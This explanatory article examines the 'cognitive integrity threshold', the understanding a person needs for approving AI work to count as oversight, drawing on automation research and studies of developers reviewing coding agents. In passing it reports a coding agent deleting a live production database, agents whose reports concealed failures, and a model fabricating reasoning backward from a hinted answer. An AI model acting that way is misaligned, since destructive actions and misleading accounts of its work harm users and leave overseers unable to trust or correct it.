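# The cognitive integrity threshold: when a person who approves AI work no longer oversees it

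## Human approval of AI work and how it can become empty

The cognitive integrity threshold is the minimum understanding of a task that a person must keep for their approval of an AI system's work to count as oversight. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, proposed the term for a situation now common in offices, where a person signs off work done by an AI system but may no longer know enough to find or explain a serious mistake in it. Someone in that position is a passive approver. Researchers had already described much the same problem in the early 1980s, in people who monitored automatic machinery. Most of the recent evidence comes from software development, where programmers now hand whole tasks to AI.

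LeadDev's *AI coding made us faster. Why did incidents increase?* (2026), an article for engineering managers, uses a story to illustrate a failure that recurs across teams, rather than to report an incident at one company. A financial technology team uses an AI assistant to restructure the service that sends out payments. The assistant adds an idempotency key, a unique token sent with each request so that a retry does not pay someone twice. The idea is sound, but the assistant puts the key in the request header, and the outside provider accepts it only in the body. Every unit test passes because the tests run against a mock, a stand-in for the provider's system. Later that week, at 11.30 at night and at peak load, payments stop arriving, although the service does not crash or show any errors.

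An engineer may approve an AI-written code change that is tidy, well commented and passes its tests, without knowing which assumptions about the provider it depends on. If the change later fails, the engineer can say that the tests passed but doesn't know where to start looking for the fault. The change could not have gone live without the engineer's approval, but that approval added nothing to what the tests had already established.

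*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer who said that when a bug appears, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The AI then fixes the bug, and the team runs regression tests to check that older features still work. A person is present throughout but leaves all the judgment to the AI and the tests.

The payment failure was a gap in testing, but it also depended on what people understood. According to LeadDev, a contract test, which checks the connection against the provider's live system, would have caught the error within minutes. But before anyone could ask for that test, somebody had to know that the mock didn't show whether the connection would work with the live system.

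### What an overseer is for

A human in the loop is a person who must act, usually by approving, before an AI system's output takes effect. The phrase describes the person's place in a procedure, while oversight is the work they should do there. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes that work as monitoring an automated system, validating what it produces, intervening in its operation or overriding it. For the payment service, that would mean watching whether money arrives, comparing the new request with the provider's documentation, halting the rollout when something looks odd, and restoring the old version. Each of these requires some knowledge of how the service works, but clicking "approve" does not.

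Organisations have several reasons to want a person in the loop. Mitchell and colleagues trace the practice to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human feedback helps train the system. They add that an agent is flexible by design, so nobody can list and test everything it might do in advance, and someone has to judge its conduct while it runs. The EU's AI Act also requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Lin and colleagues are more critical of the motives, and argue that a human in the loop who no longer follows the work protects the institution by giving it someone to blame.

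A signature is enough to show that a human authorised an action, but it prevents harm only if the person who signed could have found a reason to refuse.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how even competent and willing people lose that ability. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She argued that designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate every task they know how to automate. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Broadly, they must now check that the automatic system works and take over when it does not.

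Taking over from an automated system requires skill, but automation has removed the practice that maintained it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. Later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

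The operator also doesn't know what the process is currently doing. In manual plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over when an alarm sounds has no time to do this. A takeover also requires more skill than routine work, because it usually means that something has gone wrong, and by then the operator's skills have declined.

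Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cited experiments which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

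Bainbridge's most serious point is that the operator is poorly placed to judge the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make those decisions, it is a poor basis for accepting them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The payment service instead went quiet without an error message.

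The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may therefore need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator. She also admitted that simulators cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on a handful of operator studies, and not all of it applies to programming. Programming does not require manual skill, and people usually have more time to respond to a broken website than to a failing reactor. The points about fading knowledge and the standard of judgement apply well. The programmer may be worse off than the plant operator in one respect, because someone who approves generated code may never have understood it, whereas the operator once knew the plant.

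Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small Java program unaided, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The experimenters then planted errors in the two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in code they had written than in code they had generated, and finished the search 20% faster. The gap is modest, and each program was only a single method. Participants who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less, so how people delegate seems to matter as well as whether they do.

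### Four names for the trouble

Automation researchers have separate names for the ways a person can fail as an overseer. One of them is defined in terms of situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is going on in a system.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepting an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong | A reviewer sees an error in the log and approves anyway, because the agent reported success |
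| Complacency | Watching less closely because the automation has worked well | After a quiet year, an operator copies readings into the log without taking them in |
| Deskilling | Losing the ability to do a task because a machine now does it | A programmer who always delegates debugging can no longer trace a fault by hand |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | Losing situation awareness, and with it the ability to take over, after moving from doing the work to watching it | An engineer woken by an alarm must first find out what the service was doing |

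Real incidents rarely fit neatly into one row. In March 2026, amid press reports that AI-assisted changes had contributed to a series of incidents at Amazon, the company said that only one had involved AI tools. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon blamed an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Strictly speaking, this was automation bias only if the engineer had some reason to doubt the advice. Otherwise, the engineer did not know enough to object, and a warning to be more sceptical would have done little good.

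Lin and colleagues think a further concept is necessary, roughly because the existing ones don't fully describe whether a reviewer can still oversee the work. Automation bias describes how people behave at the moment of decision. A reviewer who defers to the machine today may still be able to work the problem out when it matters, while a suspicious reviewer may have lost that ability. Vigilance has the same limit, since a person can notice at once that something is wrong without knowing which assumption failed. Deskilling comes closer, but Lin and colleagues don't require an overseer to be fully able to do the job by hand. A developer may forget a language's syntax and remain a good overseer, as long as they can still reason about what the program must always do and how it might fail.

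### What changed with AI agents

According to Bainbridge, an operator could follow a computer's decisions in detail, but the computer would have to make them by methods and at a rate the operator could follow, even if that was less efficient technically. AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser, have moved in the other direction. Older systems gave the overseer one prediction or risk score to check, but according to Mitchell and colleagues, agents produce plans, commands and intermediate results faster than a person can meaningfully review them.

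Datadog, a software company, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) each week, according to AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents. AAIF also cites Austin Brown, a principal engineer on another team, who observed that two days of work now takes two hours, but the engineer who delivers it may not understand it well enough to fix it when it breaks in the middle of the night.

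Some of an agent's actions also leave no trace in the finished code. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a website when a small setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete. It erased the site's database, which held years of course data, and a careful review of the resulting code would not have prevented this. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud division and later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute the changes from end to end (Fortune, 2026).

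Many developers seem to review an agent's code more carefully than its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so knowing the danger is apparently not enough to prevent it. The sample was not representative, and the 61% may include people who skipped close checks only on harmless actions, which may be sensible. Even so, a team that judges its oversight by the quality of its code review could fail to notice that agent actions are being approved without scrutiny.

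Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they oversee AI agents. Few watched their agents work in real time. They put most of their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards, and they took shortcuts when reviewing. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said. He had done everything a review procedure could require, but by his own account he was not able to judge Go code. The pattern was not universal; another participant read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code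 worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems too fast and complex for exhaustive review, not as laziness. That seems fair to the developers, but it does not make the shortcuts safe.

Developers themselves see the risk. *Hedwig* (2026), which presents a design for adjusting how much a coding agent may do unasked, surveyed 21 experienced users. Their leading concerns included subtle bugs that pass review (named by 13) and the erosion of their own understanding of the code (named by 12). Developers find it hard to tell how much understanding they have lost. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviewed 76 articles and other sources, most of them by practitioners, and found accounts of developers who could not explain code that passed all its tests. The gap stayed hidden until someone had to change the code or deal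 with an incident. Because these accounts come from people who chose to write about the problem, they cannot show how common it is.

Software researcher Margaret Storey (2026) recalls a course in which student teams were building products at speed. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey dug further, she found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together.

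## How the threshold is defined

The definition of the threshold depends on what Storey's student team lacked, which Lin and colleagues call functional cognitive integrity. This is a person's ability to maintain and update a working model of a task, even when information is uncertain. The model covers the task's logic, the system's behaviour and the limits within which the system operates.

The cognitive integrity threshold is the minimum level of this ability that a person needs to check more than whether an output looks plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise and escalate cases where the work should stop. Lin and colleagues set the minimum separately for each domain, role and deployment. An engineer who approves changes to a payment service has to understand retries and the provider's rules, while a colleague who approves changes to the website's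 colours does not. If the company lets its agent release code overnight, the engineer may need to understand more, because they will have less time to look things up when something breaks.

EU policy writing uses "cognitive integrity" differently. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) uses the term to mean people's capacity to think and decide on their own terms rather than under engineered influence.

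The case for the threshold rests on four claims:

1. As people delegate reasoning to AI, their assisted performance improves while their own grasp of the task declines. Lin and colleagues call this the Capability-Comprehension Gap.
2. Current approaches to transparency, user control, AI literacy and governance do not specify what a person must still understand.
3. There is a minimum, and below it approval becomes a formality and nobody can effectively contest the output.
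4. Institutions that want to hold people accountable must keep them above that minimum.

These claims need different kinds of support. The first concerns what happens to people over time, and only measurement can settle it. The fourth concerns fairness, and it would hold even if the first turned out to be exaggerated. The developer who shipped code in Go after a month with the language gave weak approval because he had never understood much Go, not because he had lost any understanding of it.

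### Three capacities, each with its own minimum

Lin and colleagues use "verification" to mean an attempt to prove the output wrong. The overseer looks for unsupported steps and for contradictions that fluent language hides. In the payment example, the overseer would check the new request against the provider's documentation and find the misplaced key.

Reconstruction means rebuilding the assumptions, dependencies and trade-offs behind an output without an automated summary. The engineer would explain why the request carries a key, what the provider must do with the key, and what happens if the provider ignores it. Lin and colleagues observe that a finished product tends to hide the structure that makes it coherent, so an overseer who sees only the product gets no practice at reconstruction.

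Boundary awareness is knowing when not to proceed. The engineer would notice that a mock cannot show how the live provider will respond, and would hold the release until someone checked. Companies usually build automated workflows to finish tasks, which creates pressure to suppress doubt and deliver a definite answer.

According to Lin and colleagues, strength in one capacity does not make up for failure in another. A small calculation shows what this rules out. Suppose an organisation scores its overseers from 0 to 1 on each capacity, with a pass mark of 0.6. One overseer scores 0.9 for verification (V), 0.3 for reconstruction (R) and 0.8 for boundary awareness (B). The average is

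(0.9 + 0.3 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.67,

which is above the pass mark. Even the geometric mean, which punishes low scores more heavily, comes to exactly 0.6, because 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216 = 0.6³. But the rule that Lin and colleagues describe looks only at the weakest capacity:

the overseer is above the threshold only if min(V, R, B) ≥ 0.6.

Here the minimum is 0.3, so the overseer fails. The numbers are invented, since Lin and colleagues propose no scale. An organisation could reasonably set a different pass mark for each capacity, but it would still have to compare each score with its own mark rather than add the scores together.

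This overseer would often notice that something was wrong and know to stop the release, but would be unable to say which assumption had failed or what a correct version would look like. They would probably then hand the problem back to the AI, and Lin and colleagues treat debugging this way as a sign that a developer has fallen below the threshold.

An overseer who understands very little may do no harm if they refuse to approve anything they cannot follow. This challenges the rule, because extreme caution seems to protect the system even without the other two capacities. But it does so only by passing the oversight to someone else. If there is nobody else, the refusals pile up until a manager tells the overseer to be less strict.

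The capacities also depend on each other. Lin and colleagues argue that people who cannot rebuild the structure of a task lose the ability to detect subtle failures in it. If so, someone who scores 0.3 for reconstruction should rarely score 0.9 for verification. An organisation that sees both scores in the same person might suspect that its verification test contains only obvious errors.

### Two senses of "reconstruct"

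According to the position paper's abstract, the threshold "does not require full reasoning reconstruction". Yet the paper later describes an operator who can no longer reconstruct the system's logic as a passive approver. The word "full" resolves part of this conflict, since an overseer might need some of the reasoning but not all of it. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "reconstruct", which can mean two different things.

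Reconstructing a model's reasoning can mean retracing what it computed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found several paths working in parallel. One roughly estimated the sum while another determined the last digit, and together they gave 95. But if a user asks how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, the researchers needed a few hours to understand what they saw, and their method captured only a fraction of the computation. If overseers had to reconstruct reasoning in this sense, nobody would be above the threshold, including the people who built the model.

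The other meaning is building a sound justification of one's own. Six and nine make fifteen, so one writes 5 and carries 1. Then three, five and one make nine, so the answer is 95. Anyone who can do this can defend the answer, and would reject 85, without knowing about the parallel paths. The model's explanation described its computation wrongly but was a good argument for its result. An overseer can therefore check an AI's explanation as an argument while giving it little weight as a report of how the model computed the answer.

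That check needs some independence. When Anthropic's researchers gave the model a hard problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, finding intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer. A person who only follows such steps line by line may find them convincing, while someone who works out the problem separately is more likely to notice that the answer is wrong.

The philosophy paper *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) draws a similar distinction. It argues that people who ask "why?" about a decision want reasons that justify it, which a causal explanation alone does not give. Courts and safety-critical industries have strict, codified standards for these justifications, while standards elsewhere are looser, which is a reason to set the threshold separately for each role.

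Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, shows that a person can justify a finding without understanding the system that suggested it. He uses an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which researchers arrive at an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected that the geometry of a knot was related to an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. They then identified the three geometric quantities that most affected the predictions and used them to formulate a conjecture. A proof of such a conjecture does not depend on the network's inner workings.

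Duede also argues that if a doctor bases a diagnosis directly on the output of an opaque model, the doctor's inability to explain why the model points to that diagnosis can raise reasonable doubt about whether the decision is justified. The model's past accuracy gives some support, but in Duede's view usually less than most disciplines demand. A doctor who treats the output as a suggestion and then confirms it with a laboratory test is in a much stronger position. But if an AI system reports a tumour in a scan where no doctor can see one, and no other test is available, the doctor cannot build an independent justification. For that decision, even a very experienced doctor would lack the capacity to reconstruct.

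The second sense is the better reading of the threshold. Lin and colleagues describe reconstruction as rebuilding the causal structure of the task, which concerns payments or diseases, not the model's internal computation. They also ask for the understanding that oversight requires, rather than mastery of the whole task. In one sentence, though, they ask the overseer to replicate the system's reasoning when the system is unavailable, contested or incorrect, which fits this reading badly. Replicating incorrect reasoning would only repeat the mistake, so the overseer needs to reason correctly about the same task instead.

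When an agent does the work, the engineer also needs a history of its actions, because some of them leave no trace in the finished code, as when Grigorev's agent erased a database. The history doesn't need to include the computation behind those actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, so logs are a safer source for this history than the agent's own summary.

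### Telling lost understanding from bias, complacency and deskilling

Suppose an AI system recommends treating a patient for pneumonia, while a test result on the same screen points to a blood clot in the lung. A doctor who sees the result, understands it and follows the recommendation anyway shows automation bias. Another doctor has become complacent and no longer opens the results, because the system has been right for months. Both might still be able to list the conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, and say which findings would count against each, without the system's help.

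Lin and colleagues want doctors to keep that ability, known in medicine as forming a differential diagnosis. They also want doctors to understand the underlying physiology, spot contradictions, and know when to escalate. A doctor below the threshold may read every result conscientiously and still approve the treatment, because they don't understand the significance of the result that should have stopped them.

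A person can lose skill without falling below the threshold. A doctor who has let software calculate doses for years may be slow to do it by hand, but can still catch a dose that is ten times too high if they know roughly how much a patient of that size can tolerate, and why. For software developers, Lin and colleagues list the equivalent knowledge as the assumptions behind the code, its invariants (conditions that must always hold, such as never paying twice for one request), the ways it can fail and the reasons for its design.

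The line between automation bias and the threshold is less clear than these examples suggest. Lin and colleagues count the disposition to challenge an output as part of verification, so a doctor who can object but no longer wants to would also fall below the threshold. The threshold therefore partly measures willingness. Someone who has to judge an overseer will find it more useful to assess ability and willingness separately. A doctor who cannot interpret the test result needs teaching or a different role, while a doctor who ignores it may need more time per patient or a manager who tolerates delays.

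The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) proposes a more demanding standard, asking "whether that human could still do the job without the AI". In its example, a lawyer who has drafted hundreds of contracts has learned to sense a strategic omission, but may lose that sense after two years of reviewing AI drafts. An employer can test this standard by taking the AI away for a day, but it would fail some good overseers. A developer who has forgotten a language's syntax could not do the job alone at a normal pace, and neither could many editors, conductors or heads of engineering who judge other people's work well. The lawyer example is a harder problem for Lin and colleagues' standard, because it suggests that people may acquire the understanding they need only by doing the job. If so, an organisation would have to give its overseers much the same practice to meet either standard.

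### Effective oversight needs more than understanding

A person can be well above the threshold and still fail as an overseer, for instance because the stop button is broken. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the overseer's whole situation. They take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

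Causal power is a person's ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot, this may require a stop button. For an AI tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough to be able to overrule a ranking and report problems to the provider. A button that does nothing gives the person no causal power, and Sterz and colleagues call it a pseudo-option.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation in which one has to decide. The person needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they can intervene and what would follow if they did. They can be ignorant of some aspects as long as they know enough to reduce the risk.

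Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. A person who has not slept may lack it, and so may an alert, healthy person monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, if the work is too dull for any normal person to stay focused on.

The last condition is fitting intentions, because someone with knowledge and power may use them badly. A racist overseeing university admissions could override the system whenever it ranked people of colour highly. A more ordinary conflict arises when a hiring manager has to guard against unfair rankings but has also been told to invite only the strongest candidates.

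Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions together amount to a common account of moral responsibility. They summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The engineer who approved the payment change could have rejected it, was presumably alert and did not want to break anything. The engineer lacked only epistemic access. The threshold is best understood as a more detailed version of that condition, and it is stricter in one respect. An overseer who learns everything they need from an AI-generated explanation might have epistemic access while reading it. Sterz and colleagues ask what the person knows at the moment of decision, whereas Lin and colleagues ask whether the person could still reason about the task if the explanation were absent, late or in dispute.

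Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of the definition because it consists of knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the four conditions already cover. They accept that a person without competence is unlikely to be effective, and perhaps cannot be.

Sterz and colleagues compare their conditions with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which lists what overseers of high-risk systems should be able to do. Disregarding an output or stopping the system requires causal power and self-control, while understanding the system's limits and interpreting its output require epistemic access. The article barely covers intentions, and it does not mention the system's input, which Sterz and colleagues think can matter as much as the output. The Amazon engineer, for instance, could have interpreted the agent's advice correctly without knowing that it came from an outdated wiki.

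### Who has to understand: meaningful human control

Both of these accounts begin with the person who oversees. A third account, from the debate over autonomous weapons, allows someone other than the overseer to have the necessary understanding. Campaigners and governments had agreed that such weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They reject the idea that being in the loop is enough, since a person may have to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, without the information to do anything else. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

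Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies failed this condition. It gave good results by relying on snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs contained snow. It would have classified a husky standing in snow as a wolf. To satisfy the tracking condition, it would also have to give the right answer in a wide range of other circumstances, including ones that did not occur in the test.

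This idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it if it were false. Imagine someone who watches Roger Federer reach match point against Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. Because of rain, the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, but Federer goes on to win the real match as well. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it is not knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

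An approval meets Nozick's condition if the overseer would not have approved the work had it been wrong. An approval based only on tests against a mock fails this condition, since such tests pass whether or not the real provider accepts the request.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition is not met here because no one person has both kinds of understanding, although the organisation as a whole does.

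The name comes from cases in which responsibility traces back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when they crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink. Similarly, an operator who cannot control a system during an emergency may have been at fault earlier, for not checking whether they would be able to do their duty when using it. If the operator made every check they could, the fault may lie with a designer or an inspector.

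| Account | What it judges | What it requires | Whose understanding counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Whether a person retains enough understanding to oversee | Verification, reconstruction and boundary awareness, each above a minimum | The person responsible for approving the work |
| Sterz and colleagues | Whether a person can effectively reduce risk | Causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions | The person who oversees the system |
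| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Whether people and machines together remain under human control | Tracking and tracing | At least one person in the system's design or use |

An organisation could therefore satisfy the tracing condition with an approver who understands little, provided that a designer understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. This works best for machines with a narrow purpose. The makers of a lift know what it will do in any building, but the developers of a coding agent cannot know the rules of every payment provider their customers use, so the people who deploy the agent may be the only ones who can foresee a particular failure. For agents, then, the person who satisfies the tracing condition will often be someone close to the approver.

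Lin and colleagues suggest that future research also treat cognitive integrity as a property of teams, spread across roles, documents and routines. They do not explain how this fits with their rule about the weakest capacity. A team in which one member can verify and another can reconstruct might do well if the two talk before every approval, but if they work on different days, each decision still lacks one of those capacities. The example of the programmers and commanders suggests that adding up the knowledge in a department would be a mistake.

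### Objections to the threshold

One objection is that the threshold is too abstract to use. Lin and colleagues reply that they made it abstract on purpose, so that designers and institutions would have to specify the details for their own field. They offer a template for this and reject a universal checklist. Their reply is reasonable up to a point. Sterz and colleagues also deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because a factory and a hospital need different kinds of knowledge. The threshold is also more specific than most official guidance. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks set out what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision.

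The definition could still be circular. If the threshold is the understanding that real oversight requires, and real oversight is whatever happens above the threshold, the definition is uninformative. The three capacities avoid this problem because one can check whether a person can explain a failure without first deciding whether their oversight is real.

Lin and colleagues do not specify how well a person must be able to explain the AI's work, so the threshold has no pass mark. Their research agenda begins with the need to work out which kinds of understanding matter for which tasks. Sterz and colleagues also leave open how effective oversight must be. Part of a pass mark could be based on how much risk a company can tolerate. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 20 of every 1,000 changes, and the company can tolerate 5 of them reaching customers. Its overseers must then catch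 at least 15 of the 20, or 75%. That would set a standard for spotting errors in one company's work. To set one for how much an overseer must be able to reconstruct, somebody would also have to find out how well people need to understand the code to catch 75% of the errors.

Other critics doubt that people need to understand the work once AI performs it better than they do. Lin and colleagues reply that fewer failures mean fewer chances to practise, and that people must still be able to deal with rare but serious anomalies. Their reply depends on people improving matters when they intervene. The World Economic Forum reports that experts with doctorates answer about 65% of the questions correctly on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the leading model in 2026 scores roughly 94%. If their mistakes were independent, the model would be right and the expert wrong on about 33% of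 questions (0.94 × 0.35), and the reverse would be true on about 4% (0.65 × 0.06). An expert who overruled the model at every disagreement would replace a right answer with a wrong one about eight times as often as they corrected a mistake.

Benchmark questions are not typical office work, and the calculation does not refute the threshold. But it shows that verification has to mean more than preferring one's own answer. An overseer who finds that the provider's documentation contradicts the code has a reason to object even if the AI is cleverer. The calculation's objection to the threshold is strongest when the overseer has no such evidence and only their own judgement to set against the AI's.

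Lin and colleagues also reply to people who think that existing safeguards are enough. They say that work which rewards speed and discourages active reasoning will wear down even trained professionals. They also say that users may ignore, misread or overtrust explanations, which can increase confidence without improving comprehension. They respond to the complaint that more checks would slow work down by saying that light, well-placed ones are often sufficient. These replies are plausible but mostly asserted, and the last one in particular depends on how much time a light check takes and how much understanding it preserves.

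The most serious weakness is that the position paper reports no new data. It acknowledges that empirical studies still have to establish which capacities decline under which kinds of automation. The experiment by Oertel and colleagues offers some support, but a modest average difference between writing code and generating it does not reveal a level of understanding below which oversight fails, or whether people cross such a level suddenly. To find one, researchers would have to measure understanding and error-catching in the same overseers, on the same kind of work, and see how error-catching changes as understanding declines.

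## Telling a tool that supports judgement from one that replaces it

Automation researchers have run experiments that come close to this. They vary how much of a task a machine does, let people get used to the machine, and then make it fail. To rank the machines, they often use a framework published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over all or part of any stage.

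### One scan, four stages

Suppose a hospital uses AI to help read a patient's chest scan. If the AI only gathers information, it might mark a small spot on the left lung and move the scan to the top of the doctor's list. The doctor still has to work out what the spot is and search the rest of the scan for anything the AI missed.

If the AI also analyses the information, it compares the spot with last year's scan, takes the patient's age and smoking into account, and reports an 80% chance of cancer. The doctor has to decide how far to trust that figure. They also have to decide what to do about it, which may depend on information the AI doesn't have, such as how frail the patient is and whether they would accept surgery.

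When the AI also chooses an action, such as recommending a biopsy, the doctor can close the case by agreeing. A careful doctor will compare the biopsy with alternatives, such as a second scan in three months, but nothing requires them to think of any. If the AI instead set out several options, with the case for each, the doctor would choose among them rather than just accept or reject one.

Finally, the AI may order the biopsy itself, book the room and write to the patient. The only judgement left to the doctor is whether to intervene, and to do that they must first notice that something is wrong.

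A hospital can automate one stage without the next, for instance by letting software make the diagnosis and leaving treatment to doctors. Newer systems often cover several stages at once. A language model that drafts a full report with advice on what to do next covers the first three. A coding agent covers all four when it reads the files, finds the cause of a bug, picks a fix and applies it.

### What happens when the automation fails

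In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues, including Wickens, published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work or did more of the work within a stage. They reported the results as rank correlations, where +1 means that a measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means that it fell with every step, and 0 means that it had no overall tendency to rise or fall.

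| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it broke down. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the farther it falls. The evidence that more automation reduced situation awareness is weaker. The effect was barely statistically significant, and the measure combined direct tests of awareness with mistakes that Onnasch and colleagues took as signs of poor awareness.

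Onnasch and colleagues place the critical boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared machines on either side of it, more automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a failure (−0.90). They attribute this to people staying more aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves. On the chest scan, the boundary falls between reporting an 80% chance of cancer and recommending a biopsy. Onnasch and colleagues advise that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no degree of automation that brought the benefits without any of the drawbacks.

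The evidence for this boundary is thin. Apparently only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. The original papers also rarely reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues had to work with rankings. The −0.90 shows that people consistently did worse with more automation, but not how much worse.

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and argue that these four give little support for the trade-off in complex work. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how people coped after a failure, and it found that the degree of automation made no difference to that or to anything else it measured. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators were more aware of the situation when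 the system automated more of their procedures.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then reported a test of the trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, and did not find it. The defenders of the lumberjack effect were not persuaded. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, reply that weaknesses in the simulation, the measures and the results limit what anyone can conclude from that test. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

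For now, it is reasonable to treat the boundary between supporting judgement and replacing it as a warning, though nobody has established it for experts. A hospital that switches from software that estimates probabilities to software that recommends biopsies has some reason to retest its doctors, but shouldn't assume they will get worse.

Designers may also struggle to rank real systems in this way. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots. Several later dropped the levels, because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic thrust and other features on and off in combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found such levels useful, and nobody said yes.

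### How finished answers discourage checking

The four stages describe the machine, but whether a tool replaces someone's judgement also depends on the person using it. Lin and colleagues say that a tool begins to replace judgement when the person can no longer recover the reasoning they have handed over. By that standard, the same recommendation can support one doctor's judgement and replace another's. A radiologist who has already studied the scan can compare the AI's advice with their own view, but a trainee who has never had to decide on a biopsy may have nothing to compare it with.

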